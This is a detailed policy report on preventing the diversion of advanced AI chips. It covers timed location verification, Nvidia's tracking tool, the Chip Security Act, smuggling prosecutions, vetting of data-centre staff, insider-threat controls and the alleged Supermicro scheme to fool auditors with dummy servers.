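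Operators also sell working equipment when they upgrade. A VEU operator needed BIS's permission to transfer advanced chips to companies from restricted countries, or to anyone likely to help divert chips there. An approved operator with sites in several countries had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between them under its authorisation. Second-hand buyers also have reason to check, since knowingly buying smuggled chips can break US law. The advisory on Mondaq suggests they investigate every party in the chain of custody and verify that earlier sellers had the right licences.

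### Locating a chip by timing its replies

Location verification could show where a chip is between inspections. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres from the server for each millisecond of the round trip.

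Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip should be in Johor, just across the border in Malaysia. A reply within 2 milliseconds puts the chip no more than about 200 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre, or about 17 by radio, which is faster. A smuggler could delay the reply but couldn't shorten the radio time, because no signal travels faster than light.

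A late reply is much weaker evidence of the chip's location than a quick one, because network congestion or a long cable route can delay it. The server therefore has to repeat the test and use the fastest result. Several landmark servers around the region can narrow down the location further.

The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) relayed in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart. A chip moved from Singapore to a warehouse in Johor might appear not to have moved. The method also can't detect remote use, because renting out a chip doesn't change the timing.

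The time a signal takes to reach a chip and return is much better evidence of the chip's location than its internet address. In October 2026, the security firm Lava reported finding 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips at addresses registered to China, through monitoring pages that anyone could open. Lava cautioned that a VPN or similar relay could make hardware elsewhere appear to be in China, and that its finding did not establish an export violation, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). Smugglers could likewise give a chip in Shenzhen a Malaysian address, but this would not defeat a timed test, because the signal would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back.

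To defeat the timing check, a smuggler would have to copy a chip's secret key and use it near the landmark server, or tamper with the server or the software that records the result. These attacks are difficult, but well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place, according to a Tech Times report relayed by Voltgrid News. A smuggler could more easily keep the chip off the internet. Location verification can't find a disconnected chip, but it can show that the chip has stopped replying. The rules would then need to set a deadline for the owner to explain why or show the chip to an inspector, because otherwise a smuggler could avoid the check just by disconnecting the chip.

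### Nvidia's position

In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. Late that year, Nvidia privately demonstrated optional software that estimated a chip's location from communication delays with the company's own servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. China's cybersecurity regulator had asked whether such features could give the United States a hidden way into customers' systems, and Nvidia denied that they could.

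The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that mandatory chip tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who is working on the tracking legislation, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

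On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia says it already covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as a single very large data centre can hold. Use of the tool had been optional, and smugglers were unlikely to opt in, so one can infer little from this figure about how well the tool detects diversion.

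The operator installs the software, which sends readings to a cloud service run by Nvidia, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The software works with three generations of chips but cryptographically confirms identity only for the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and not for Hopper, which includes the H100. This limit may be due more to the product than the hardware, since Transformer reported in 2025 that developers had demonstrated timed location checks on H100s.

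Nvidia has not set a date for the new requirement or disclosed how it will enforce it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has announced no penalties for customers that fail to comply. Nvidia could refuse to supply more chips, which would matter to a growing cloud company but not to a shell company that planned to disappear after one order. A smuggler might also avoid being counted as a neocloud by posing as a university or a manufacturer that wants the chips for itself.

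### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make such checks mandatory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), that version did not require companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch, and it let some existing security practices count toward compliance. The Commerce Department could also waive some requirements that would harm American competitiveness.

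Under the March text, the department would have a year after the bill became law to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to reliably verify whether someone had diverted the chips, "to the maximum extent practicable". The department could choose among several methods, including timed signals and periodic audits or inventories at the approved site. The duty would apply when somebody exported or transferred a chip, so it apparently would not cover chips already abroad until they moved again.

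If audits took place every few months at predictable times, operators could hide evidence beforehand, as they could before any announced visit. For this reason, Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the arithmetic of sampling supports the objection. The department could choose dates at random without a change in the law, since the word "periodic" does not rule this out.

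After the Megaspeed scandal, members of both parties tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December 2026 (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The defence bill had not yet passed, though Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

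Eastland reports that the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so an exporter might comply with regular stock counts and no location tracking. That appears to be less than Senator Elizabeth Warren described when she said the measure would tag every chip that leaves the United States so that officials can tell which country it goes to.

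### Cases in which papers or labels hid the destination

Prosecutors have described several schemes that an inspection at the supposed destination would probably have exposed. The table shows the status of the ALX, Janford and Gatekeeper cases as of February 2026.

| Case | Charge | Value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore servers, February 2025 | Fraud against server suppliers | About $390 million in transactions | Three men charged; apparently no verdict yet |
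| ALX Solutions, August 2025 | Knowingly exporting AI chips to China illegally | About $1 million from one Chinese company, plus other payments | Two people charged |
| Janford Realtor, November 2025 | Conspiracy to export AI chips to China illegally | Nearly $4 million in transfers from China | Four people charged |
| Operation Gatekeeper, December 2025 | Exporting and attempting to export controlled chips to China | At least $160 million in chips | One guilty plea; two others charged |
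| US arrest, October 2026 | Sending servers to China under false papers | More than $300 million in servers | One man arrested |

In the Singapore case, prosecutors accuse the men of lying to suppliers about who would use the servers. The charge is fraud, so prosecutors need not show that exporting the servers broke Singapore's own law. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said in March 2025 that the servers came from Dell and Supermicro, might contain Nvidia chips, and had gone to Malaysia. He did not know whether they had stayed there. Transformer relays reports that evidence of smuggling to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek led to the charges. An anonymous tip started the investigation. The suppliers appear to have relied on a false statement about the final user, which proof of installation would have tested directly.

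ALX Solutions, a Californian company, allegedly sent chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. According to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026), the company failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore, which is an official visit to confirm that goods reached the stated user and remain in the stated use. The physical check worked in this case, but BIS checks only some shipments, and the alleged exports spanned October 2022 to July 2025.

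The Janford defendants allegedly bought chips through a Florida front company with no legitimate role in the industry. They are accused of forging contracts to make it seem that the chips were for users in Malaysia and Thailand. A seller would have had a good chance of exposing the forgeries by asking those users to show where they would install the chips. The same check might have helped with the servers in the October 2026 arrest, whose papers listed Malaysia and Singapore as destinations, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026).

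The Gatekeeper network allegedly began its deception inside the United States. Morrison Foerster reports that from 2023 the network used straw purchasers, who buy on behalf of a hidden customer, to claim that chips were for users in America or places such as Taiwan and Thailand. A sale within the United States does not ordinarily need an export licence, so the seller has less reason to ask where the chips will go. Workers at American warehouses covered the maker's logo with an invented brand, and the network described the chips on shipping papers as "adapters" or "contactor controllers". The defendant who pleaded guilty had received more than $50 million in transfers originating in China.

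Nobody confirmed that the American buyers had installed the chips, and the false descriptions could mislead a customs officer who checked only the papers and the box, though investigators stopped some of the shipments. Relabelling would not have changed a chip's cryptographic identity, but an inspector could have read it before export only by opening the box and powering up the chip. After export, a timed test could have shown that the chip was in China, but only if its new owner connected it to the internet and left the software running.

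## Vetting employees before they get access

Employees can defeat most checks on a data centre's hardware, for instance by reporting a working chip as faulty and carrying it out. Employers try to reduce this risk by checking employees' identity, history and ties before giving them access. As of early December 2026, no general US rule requires foreign data centres to do this, though a licence or a supplier's contract can.

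### Who needs vetting

The obvious people to vet are those who can be alone with the servers, such as technicians, guards and, in many buildings, cleaners. System administrators can do more damage without entering the building. An administrator in another country can open an account for an undisclosed customer, delete the logs or copy model weights. Contractors often have the same access as employees, but other companies hire them, so the operator may know little more than their names. An engineer sent by a server maker to replace faulty parts can explain leaving with a chip more easily than anyone else.

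Some people who can divert chips never enter a data centre. A logistics clerk at a distributor can change the delivery address after the customer checks. A salesperson on commission can vouch for a doubtful buyer.

Executives are the hardest to vet, because the people who would do it work for them. Nvidia disclosed on 4 December 2026 that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and its former head of sales, Jay Puri, are subjects of an independent investigation, according to Infobae's *El directorio de Nvidia reveló que Jensen Huang es el foco* (2026). Outside lawyers are examining whether two relationships broke US law or Nvidia's conflict-of-interest policy: Jensen Huang's with Alice Huang, formerly of Megaspeed, and Puri's with a former sales executive at the server maker Super Micro. The board said that senior managers had failed to report their relationships as the policy requires. Nobody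 has publicly established that Alice Huang was a spy, but even without any question of spying, a chip company would want to know about a relationship between its head of sales and an executive at a server maker.

Nvidia has also announced two new posts, a chief compliance officer who will report to both the chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the board, and a chief security officer who will report to Huang, according to IBTimes UK's *'Does Not Intend to Reinstate'*. A security officer is poorly placed to investigate his own boss, so the board itself probably has to arrange for outsiders to vet top executives.

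### From passport to decision

Suppose a network engineer applies for a job at a data centre in Johor. The employer first establishes who she is. It should examine her original passport in front of her, because an emailed scan does not show that she holds the passport. It should also read the passport's electronic chip and compare the stored photograph with her face. The employer also has to confirm her right to work. This is mainly an immigration matter, but it provides another official document to compare with the passport.

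She then lists her jobs and degrees, and the employer confirms them through contacts it has found itself, since a referee she names may be a friend. In Malaysia she can also supply a statement from the compulsory pension fund, which records employers' monthly contributions. The statement is harder to forge than a letter and may reveal a job she left out. Universities will usually confirm a degree. If the law allows, the employer asks for a police certificate and looks for relevant offences such as theft, fraud or smuggling. Software compares her name with the sanctions lists, but spelling causes the same problems as it does when sellers screen customers.

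For a job with access to advanced chips, employers should also ask about money and foreign ties, though many would not. The employer asks which companies the candidate owns or directs, whether they have large debts, and who else pays them. It can also search company registers for the candidate's name. If a relative or in-law sells second-hand servers, the employer should discuss this with the candidate. Foreign ties include a retainer from a former employer abroad, a research grant from a foreign government, or shares in a Chinese start-up that the candidate would lose if they fell out with its founders.

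An interviewer asks the candidate about any discrepancies. Someone other than the hiring manager should then decide, using written criteria. The employer can let her into the server halls only with an escort, or offer her a job that needs no access, instead of granting full access or rejecting her. If it turns her down, it should tell her why and let her respond, because she may be able to show quickly that a database has confused her with someone else.

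Vetting results go out of date. Software can compare all staff with the sanctions lists every night, but a fuller check is realistic only every few years or when someone moves to a more sensitive job. Monitoring covers what employees do between checks.

### The standard BIS set for trusted data centres

The most detailed published standard for staff at AI data centres appears to be paragraph 18 of Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the EAR. It was part of the repealed Data Center VEU programme, so it is no longer binding. BIS instructions required operators applying to the programme to submit a personnel security plan and describe how they controlled employees' physical and electronic access.

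In paragraph 18, BIS required a plan for vetting everyone with access to the data centre or its systems. The operator had to screen people who could enter without an escort against the Treasury's sanctions lists. Among them, it had to exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of a restricted country, or for an organisation on the Entity List or a sanctions list. Those who had worked for any other company headquartered in a restricted country needed additional vetting for continuing ties, obligations or anything else that might "incentivize them to act on behalf of" an organisation based there.

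The exclusion is very broad if read literally. It has no time limit and no minimum rank, so it covers someone who taught at a state school in Chengdu thirty years ago. It also covers any Iranian man who has done compulsory military service, even if he later fled the country as a refugee.

Yet it misses people who seem riskier than the schoolteacher. An engineer who studied at a Chinese military university but never worked there has no employment history to disqualify him. Only the general vetting plan covered administrators who worked from home and never entered the building, and the operator could largely choose what that plan contained. The paragraph did not cover sales staff with no access to the building or its systems. The exclusion also depends on applicants being honest about their work history, and an intelligence officer sent to infiltrate a data centre will hide his.

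BIS was to consider separately any counterintelligence concerns about owners and senior managers involving the governments, companies or nationals of restricted countries. The operator, its parents and its subsidiaries also could not have ties, including joint research, to certain military and military-intelligence bodies. This requirement covered their employees too, but only "in their professional capacities", so a manager's private friendship with an officer would apparently not have counted.

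There is little evidence of how the standard would have worked. Hogan Lovells (2025) noted that paragraph 18 would not take effect until 15 January 2026. Before then, BIS told its officials not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which had introduced the paragraph.

### Federal security controls and government clearances

The supplement also required data centres to meet standards from NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes mainly for federal computer systems. Under control PS-3, an organisation must screen people before authorising their access, and screen them again under conditions and at intervals that it sets. Control PS-7 requires the organisation to set security requirements for companies that supply contractors, monitor the companies' compliance, and require prompt notice when a contractor with a badge or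 log-in leaves or changes jobs. Without this notice, a data centre may leave a former contractor's account open for months.

BIS named PS-7 explicitly. PS-3 applied through FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's approval scheme for cloud services. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm compliance every year. The assessor could establish that the operator had screened everyone its policy required it to screen, but this would not show that the screening would catch a Chinese agent.

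PS-3 leaves the content of the screening largely to the organisation, while paragraph 18 told operators which past employers to look for. Both are less thorough than a government security clearance. Applicants for a US clearance complete a long questionnaire about relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and much else. Investigators search government records that private employers can't see, and may interview former neighbours and colleagues. Officials then decide using 13 published guidelines, which cover subjects such as foreign influence and financial trouble. A contractor's employee who faces refusal can usually ask for a hearing before an administrative judge.

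Security clearances are ordinarily open only to US citizens, so most employees of a Malaysian data centre could not get one. The United States Code's *Security vetting for foreign nationals* requires the Secretary of Defense to develop uniform standards and a centralised process for vetting foreigners who need access to the Defense Department's systems, facilities or information. A private operator in Johor has to attempt similar vetting with public records and what applicants tell it.

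### Why most of the people flagged are innocent

Even a fairly accurate check will mostly flag innocent people if very few employees have a hidden tie to a restricted country's government. Suppose 4 of a company's 2,000 staff have such a tie, and the company's check finds half of them but wrongly flags 3 percent of everyone else. The check correctly flags 2 people, misses 2, and wrongly flags about 60 (0.03 × 1,996), so only about 1 in 31 of the people flagged has a hidden tie.

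The check still provides information. Each employee had a 1 in 500 chance of having a hidden tie before the check. That chance is now 16 times higher for those flagged and about half as high for the 1,938 who passed. This may justify questioning the 62 flagged employees further, but not dismissing them. To make half of the flags correct without catching more people with hidden ties, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 3 percent to about 0.1 percent, which no check based on CVs and databases is likely to achieve.

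The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, made a similar calculation in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It imagined 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and assumed the polygraph was more accurate than the evidence suggested it would be in screening. The table compares the council's results with the data-centre example.

| Check | Real cases | Caught | Innocent people flagged | Missed |
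|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre example, 2,000 staff | 4 | 2 | 60 | 2 |
| Polygraph set to catch 80% of spies, 10,000 staff | 10 | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Polygraph set to limit false alarms, 10,000 staff | 10 | 2 | 39 | 8 |

The council concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate for government agencies to rely on when screening employees. It accepted that the test might deter some spies or lead some to confess. Background checks may have similar benefits, since a person with a fake degree may not apply to a company known to call universities to verify degrees. A 1988 law bars most private employers in the United States from using polygraphs on job applicants.

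An employer can raise the share of real cases among the people it flags by checking in stages. Suppose a closer inquiry into the 62 people correctly clears nine in ten of the innocent and wrongly clears one in ten of the others. About eight people would remain, few enough for a senior manager to consider individually, and they would probably include both real cases. However, the closer inquiry would not catch the two people the first check missed, so the company also needs defences that do not depend on knowing who is disloyal.

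These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how many data-centre employees have hidden ties. The assumed false-alarm rate may also be too low for Southeast Asia. If one in ten of the 2,000 employees had once worked for a company headquartered in China, paragraph 18 would have required additional vetting for 200 people on that ground alone.

### What goes wrong abroad

An employer in Johor can confirm a Malaysian applicant's past with a few calls, but it may be unable to check the past of someone who spent ten years in Russia or China. Former employers may not answer, and police records may be closed to foreigners. Any reply may be hard to trust, because a government that places an agent abroad can also supply documents that support his story. Private investigators take risks by asking. In March 2023, Chinese police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American background investigation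 firm, and detained five of its Chinese employees.

Privacy law limits what an employer may ask even where the records are good. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a private employer may generally process records of criminal convictions only if EU or national law authorises it. The regulation also lets an employer use personal data to meet a legal obligation, but only one imposed by EU or national law, so a condition in an American export licence is not enough by itself. The employer can instead argue that it has a legitimate interest in the information, which it must weigh against the employee's rights. Malaysia's data protection law treats information about alleged offences as sensitive and generally requires the applicant's explicit consent. Most applicants who want the job will consent, but it is doubtful how freely they do so.

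#### North Korean remote workers

A background check does not screen an applicant who uses another person's identity. North Korea has exploited this on a large scale to place its computer specialists in remote jobs at Western companies. The worker applies under a stolen or borrowed identity, often an American's, so the check may find a real person with a clean record. When the company hires him, it sends a laptop to an address in the United States, where an accomplice keeps it switched on and connected. The worker controls it from China, Russia or elsewhere, so his log-ins appear to come from an American home.

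Christina Chapman, who ran one of these "laptop farms" in Arizona, was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. The Justice Department said her scheme used 68 stolen identities, placed workers at 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. A month earlier, the department had announced searches of 29 suspected laptop farms in 16 states. It said North Korean workers had got jobs at more than 100 American companies, and that one worker had accessed export-controlled data at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. In December 2025, Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, said the company had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Korean operatives from joining since April 2024.

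Interviews do not reliably expose the fraud. In 2024 KnowBe4, an American security-training company, held four video interviews with an applicant and ran a background check before hiring him as a software engineer. It discovered that he was a North Korean using a stolen identity and an altered photograph only after his new laptop began loading malicious software. The company said he had not gained access to its systems or taken any data.

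Technicians who replace faulty chips have to work on site, so this risk mainly concerns administrators, programmers and support staff who work remotely. Employers can make the fraud much harder by meeting each new remote worker once in person to check their passport and hand over the laptop. The air fare is trivial for a worker who will control thousands of chips. If a remote job attracts many fraudulent applications, a larger share of the people flagged will be real cases than in the 2,000-person example.

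#### People who change after hiring

Vetting before employment can't detect an intention that an employee forms later. In 2013 Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, then the government's adviser on protective security, published a study of about 120 insider cases. Only 6 percent involved people who had joined the organisation in order to abuse their access. Most of the others acted on their own initiative, and outsiders recruited or exploited a smaller number. Few if any of the cases concerned AI chips, and the study probably undercounts infiltrators, because successful ones are the least likely to be discovered. Even so, it suggests that most insiders had no plan to abuse their access when they were hired.

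A sensitive tie can also develop without anyone recruiting the employee. Jensen Huang has led Nvidia since co-founding it in 1993, long before Megaspeed became a customer. Nvidia could have learned of his relationship with a Megaspeed executive only through later disclosure, and Infobae reports that the company found weaknesses in its controls over such disclosures by senior managers.

### Screening for ties or for nationality

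Employers told vaguely to look for foreign influence may treat "ties to China" as meaning "Chinese", because that is the easiest way to apply the instruction. The damage could extend well beyond the people they reject. For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities around the time the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage. About 72 percent said they did not feel safe as researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States. Data-centre engineers may feel differently from professors, but if an operator drives away skilled Chinese staff, Chinese companies may hire them.

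Screening employees by their ties gives different results from screening by nationality. For example, an employer that screened by nationality would accept a Malaysian who had worked for six years at Huawei, which is on the Entity List. It would reject a Chinese citizen who had moved to Singapore as a child and only ever worked for a local bank. Paragraph 18 would have excluded the Malaysian, while the Chinese citizen's work history would have raised no concern.

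The US Immigration and Nationality Act generally forbids employers to reject US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires the restriction. The EAR's deemed-exports rule does not require it, though companies sometimes believe it does. The rule treats permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum like citizens, so showing them controlled technology is not an export. The Act's citizenship provision does not protect a Chinese engineer on a temporary work visa, and his employer may need a licence before showing him the technology. A separate law still forbids discrimination based on national origin.

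The Justice Department has enforced these rules against companies that cited export compliance. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the department found that it had demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents, such as unexpired foreign passports. In August 2023 the department also sued SpaceX, alleging that it had discouraged refugees and people granted asylum from applying and had refused to hire them. SpaceX denied this and challenged the proceedings in court, and the department moved to drop the case in February 2025. The law did not change, but an employer might reasonably conclude that the department had become less interested in such cases.

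These protections do little for a Malaysian applying for a job in Johor, where local law governs hiring. In January 2025 Singapore passed a Workplace Fairness Act that bars employers from discriminating on grounds including nationality. The government planned to bring it into force in 2027. Once it is in force, an American licence condition requiring a Singaporean data centre to reject Chinese citizens could make it impossible for the operator to comply with both the condition and the act. A condition requiring checks on past employers would be easier to reconcile with the act.

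Chinese officials can put pressure on people through their family, property and business interests in China, and an employer can ask everyone about these ties. People who favour screening by nationality cite this pressure and China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires citizens to support intelligence work. But a Malaysian whose factory is in Shenzhen may be more exposed than a Chinese citizen whose whole family has emigrated. Another passport also offers little reassurance, since two of the four people charged in the Janford smuggling case were American citizens.

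Most people who have worked for the Chinese government are Chinese, so a rule against hiring them falls mainly on Chinese applicants, even if the employer asks everyone the same questions and the rule never mentions nationality. The employer can defend such a rule if it considers what each person did, how long ago, and whether any obligation remains. Under paragraph 18, operators were to make this assessment only for people who had worked for unlisted companies, and to exclude former state employees automatically. If BIS puts similar terms into a licence, it could require individual assessment for both groups. A recently retired Chinese intelligence officer would still fail, but the Iranian refugee would have a chance to explain his military service.

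## Detecting and limiting insider threats after hiring

An employer that hires an honest engineer still needs to notice if she later falls into debt, starts a company in Shenzhen or lends her password to a friend. It also has to organise work so that she can do little harm before anyone notices. Companies call this an insider-threat programme. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) explains how to run one in its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide. CISA first issued the guide in 2020 and revised it on 9 September 2026, adding advice on remote work, AI and hostile departures, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The guide is advisory, and no general export rule requires a foreign data centre to follow it.

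### Define, detect, assess, manage

CISA divides the work of managing insider threats into four steps. In the first, the operator defines what it needs to protect and who can reach it. In an AI data centre, the things to protect would include the chips, spare parts, the system that opens customer accounts, any model weights on the machines, and the logs.

The second step is to detect people whose "observable, concerning behaviors" suggest a risk. Suppose a technician in Johor enters the server hall at 3 a.m. on four nights when he is not scheduled to work. In the same month he reports six faulty chips, while his colleagues report about one each. The security desk has the door records and the maintenance team has the repair records, so nobody will connect the two unless someone is assigned to compare them.

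The operator then assesses what it has found. It would close the case if it learned that the technician had swapped shifts with a colleague whose child was ill, and that the supplier had tested all six chips and found them faulty. If the supplier had received only four, the operator would have to manage the risk, which could mean questioning the technician, escorting him in the server hall, suspending his access or calling the police.

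MeriTalk reports that CISA recommends having a team from several departments run the programme. At a data centre, the team would probably include the heads of physical security, IT security and human resources, the export compliance officer and a lawyer. Together they can see door and camera records, network logs, complaints and resignations, customer approvals and stock counts. The lawyer advises which of these records the team may lawfully combine. An operator with 40 employees might manage with three people who meet once a month.

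### Limiting what one person can do

Detection takes time, so the operator also needs controls that work even if it suspects nobody. One is least access, which limits each employee to what the job requires, for as long as the job requires it. A technician who replaces chips does not need to open customer accounts. This control mainly protects secrets such as model weights, though it also reduces the number of people who could give a restricted customer remote access.

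An operator can protect weights further by limiting how fast data leaves the building. A model with a trillion weights fills about a terabyte if each weight takes one byte. At 10 megabits per second, sending it out would take more than nine days, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a hard drive. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced such limits.

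To prevent diversion, the operator can require two people to approve and witness the removal of any chip or server. The operator should assign the pairs itself and take the second person from a different team, because two corrupt friends could otherwise arrange to share a night shift. If 4 of 2,000 employees were corrupt, the chance that two picked at random would both be corrupt is only about 1 in 330,000, but that figure does not apply when employees can choose their partners.

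Having compliance staff rather than salespeople approve customers is relevant to both diversion and remote use. The compliance officer also needs to report to someone outside the sales department, because a head of sales could overrule the officer when a large order is at stake.

An administrator who secretly opens an account for a restricted customer will want to delete the evidence. The operator can immediately send every log entry to a second system that other people run and the administrator can't alter. Each entry can also include a hash of the previous one, which is a short code computed from that entry's contents. If someone changes an old entry, it will no longer match the hash stored in the next. The administrator might stop the logging before acting, so the second system should raise an alarm if entries stop arriving. Such logs help most against remote use and the theft of files.

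Technicians who install and repair chips should not also count them, because they could hide a theft by reporting a full rack. Staff from finance or another site can do the count, provided they read the chips' electronic identities themselves instead of copying the technicians' list. This control addresses only the diversion of chips.

Reporting channels can expose any of the three losses. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners studied 1,921 cases of workplace fraud for *Occupational Fraud 2024* and found that tips exposed 43 percent of them, about three times as many as internal audits did. About half the tips came from employees and about a third from customers and suppliers, so a data centre should take reports from outsiders too. Most of these cases involved stolen money or false accounts, and the figures exclude undetected fraud. Still, people who plan to move several tonnes of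 servers need drivers, packers and clerks, any of whom might report them.

When someone leaves, the operator should cancel badges and log-ins at once, change any shared passwords and collect equipment. Arries (2026) reports that the revised CISA guide recommends these precautions especially for involuntary departures, including removing access according to risk and preventing unescorted visits afterwards. They mainly prevent theft of secrets and sabotage. *Insider Threat Study* (2005), by Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, examined 49 cases of computer sabotage for the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University and found that 59 percent of the saboteurs were former employees or contractors. But an employee who plans to steal files may copy them before resigning, so the operator should also review what a departing employee has recently downloaded.

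### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers made by Supermicro, an American company, to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* identifies them as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a Supermicro co-founder, board member and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker and "fixer". Each was charged with conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, and to defraud the United States.

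Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian company (Company-1 in the indictment) what to order. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming they were for its own use. It then allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. The $2.5 billion is the value of Company-1's purchases, though press reports often give it as the value diverted. Prosecutors give a figure for diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China.

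Supermicro's compliance team became suspicious as Company-1's orders grew, and it put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds removed. Chang is also accused of controlling auditors' access, arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space.

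The defendants allegedly put thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working replicas, in warehouses where auditors expected to find Company-1's purchases. Fortune (2026) reports that they organised a team to set up the dummies and arranged the team's meals. During one audit, Sun allegedly gave photographs and videos of the dummies to an auditor who was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment paid for by Company-1 (Scannell, 2026, *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*). Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker allegedly using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025.

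Supermicro put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun on the day the charges became public. Liaw later resigned from the board. In a letter to stakeholders (Supermicro, 2026), the chief executive called the company a victim of schemes that had deceived its compliance team and federal authorities. Prosecutors have not charged the company.

Two independent directors then led an inquiry and hired a law firm and forensic accountants to help. In August 2026 the company announced that the inquiry had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme. The company had also dismissed some staff in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company policy, according to Asianet Newsable's *SMCI Clears Senior Management In Export Control Investigation*. Investigators examined Company-1's transactions and those of some other buyers of controlled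 products, according to *美超微完成獨立調查、強化出口合規機制 3人涉違反美出口管制法遭訴* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The finding about current managers doesn't cover Liaw, who had already left.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, under a deal with prosecutors. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he will be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang had not appeared in court by 10 October. Sun's plea supports the account of a diversion scheme but does not establish what Liaw or Chang did.

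### What might have exposed the alleged scheme

Background checks would probably have revealed little. Liaw co-founded Supermicro in 1993, decades before the chip controls. Chang is a citizen of Taiwan, which is not a restricted country. Both men allegedly worked closely with brokers whose customers were in China, but a sales executive can have ordinary reasons to know such people. Requiring them to disclose who else was paying them might have helped, but only if they answered honestly.

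The controls on their work seem more promising. The table assumes that the allegations are true.

| Alleged step | Control that might have exposed it | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sales executives got shipment holds removed | Only compliance staff can lift a hold, and they must record why | A senior executive puts pressure on them |
| Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor | Compliance chooses the auditor and pays all expenses | Company-1 bribes the auditor privately |
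| The defendants produced false leases | Compliance contacts the landlord and the electricity company directly | The landlord is part of the scheme |
| Sun supplied photographs of dummies | Auditors accept only evidence they collect themselves | The auditor lies about having visited |
| Workers staged dummy servers | Inspectors pick servers and switch them on | Company-1 borrows working servers |

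The compliance team could have tested the leases with a simple calculation. If an eight-chip server costs about $300,000, $2.5 billion buys roughly 8,300 of them. At 10 kilowatts each, they need about 83 megawatts, excluding cooling. (Servers with B200 chips cost more but also use more power, so the total would be similar.) A site that large needs a major grid connection, which the electricity company can confirm. If Company-1 had replied that the servers were still in storage, the team could have asked why it was leaving billions of dollars' worth of scarce chips unused.

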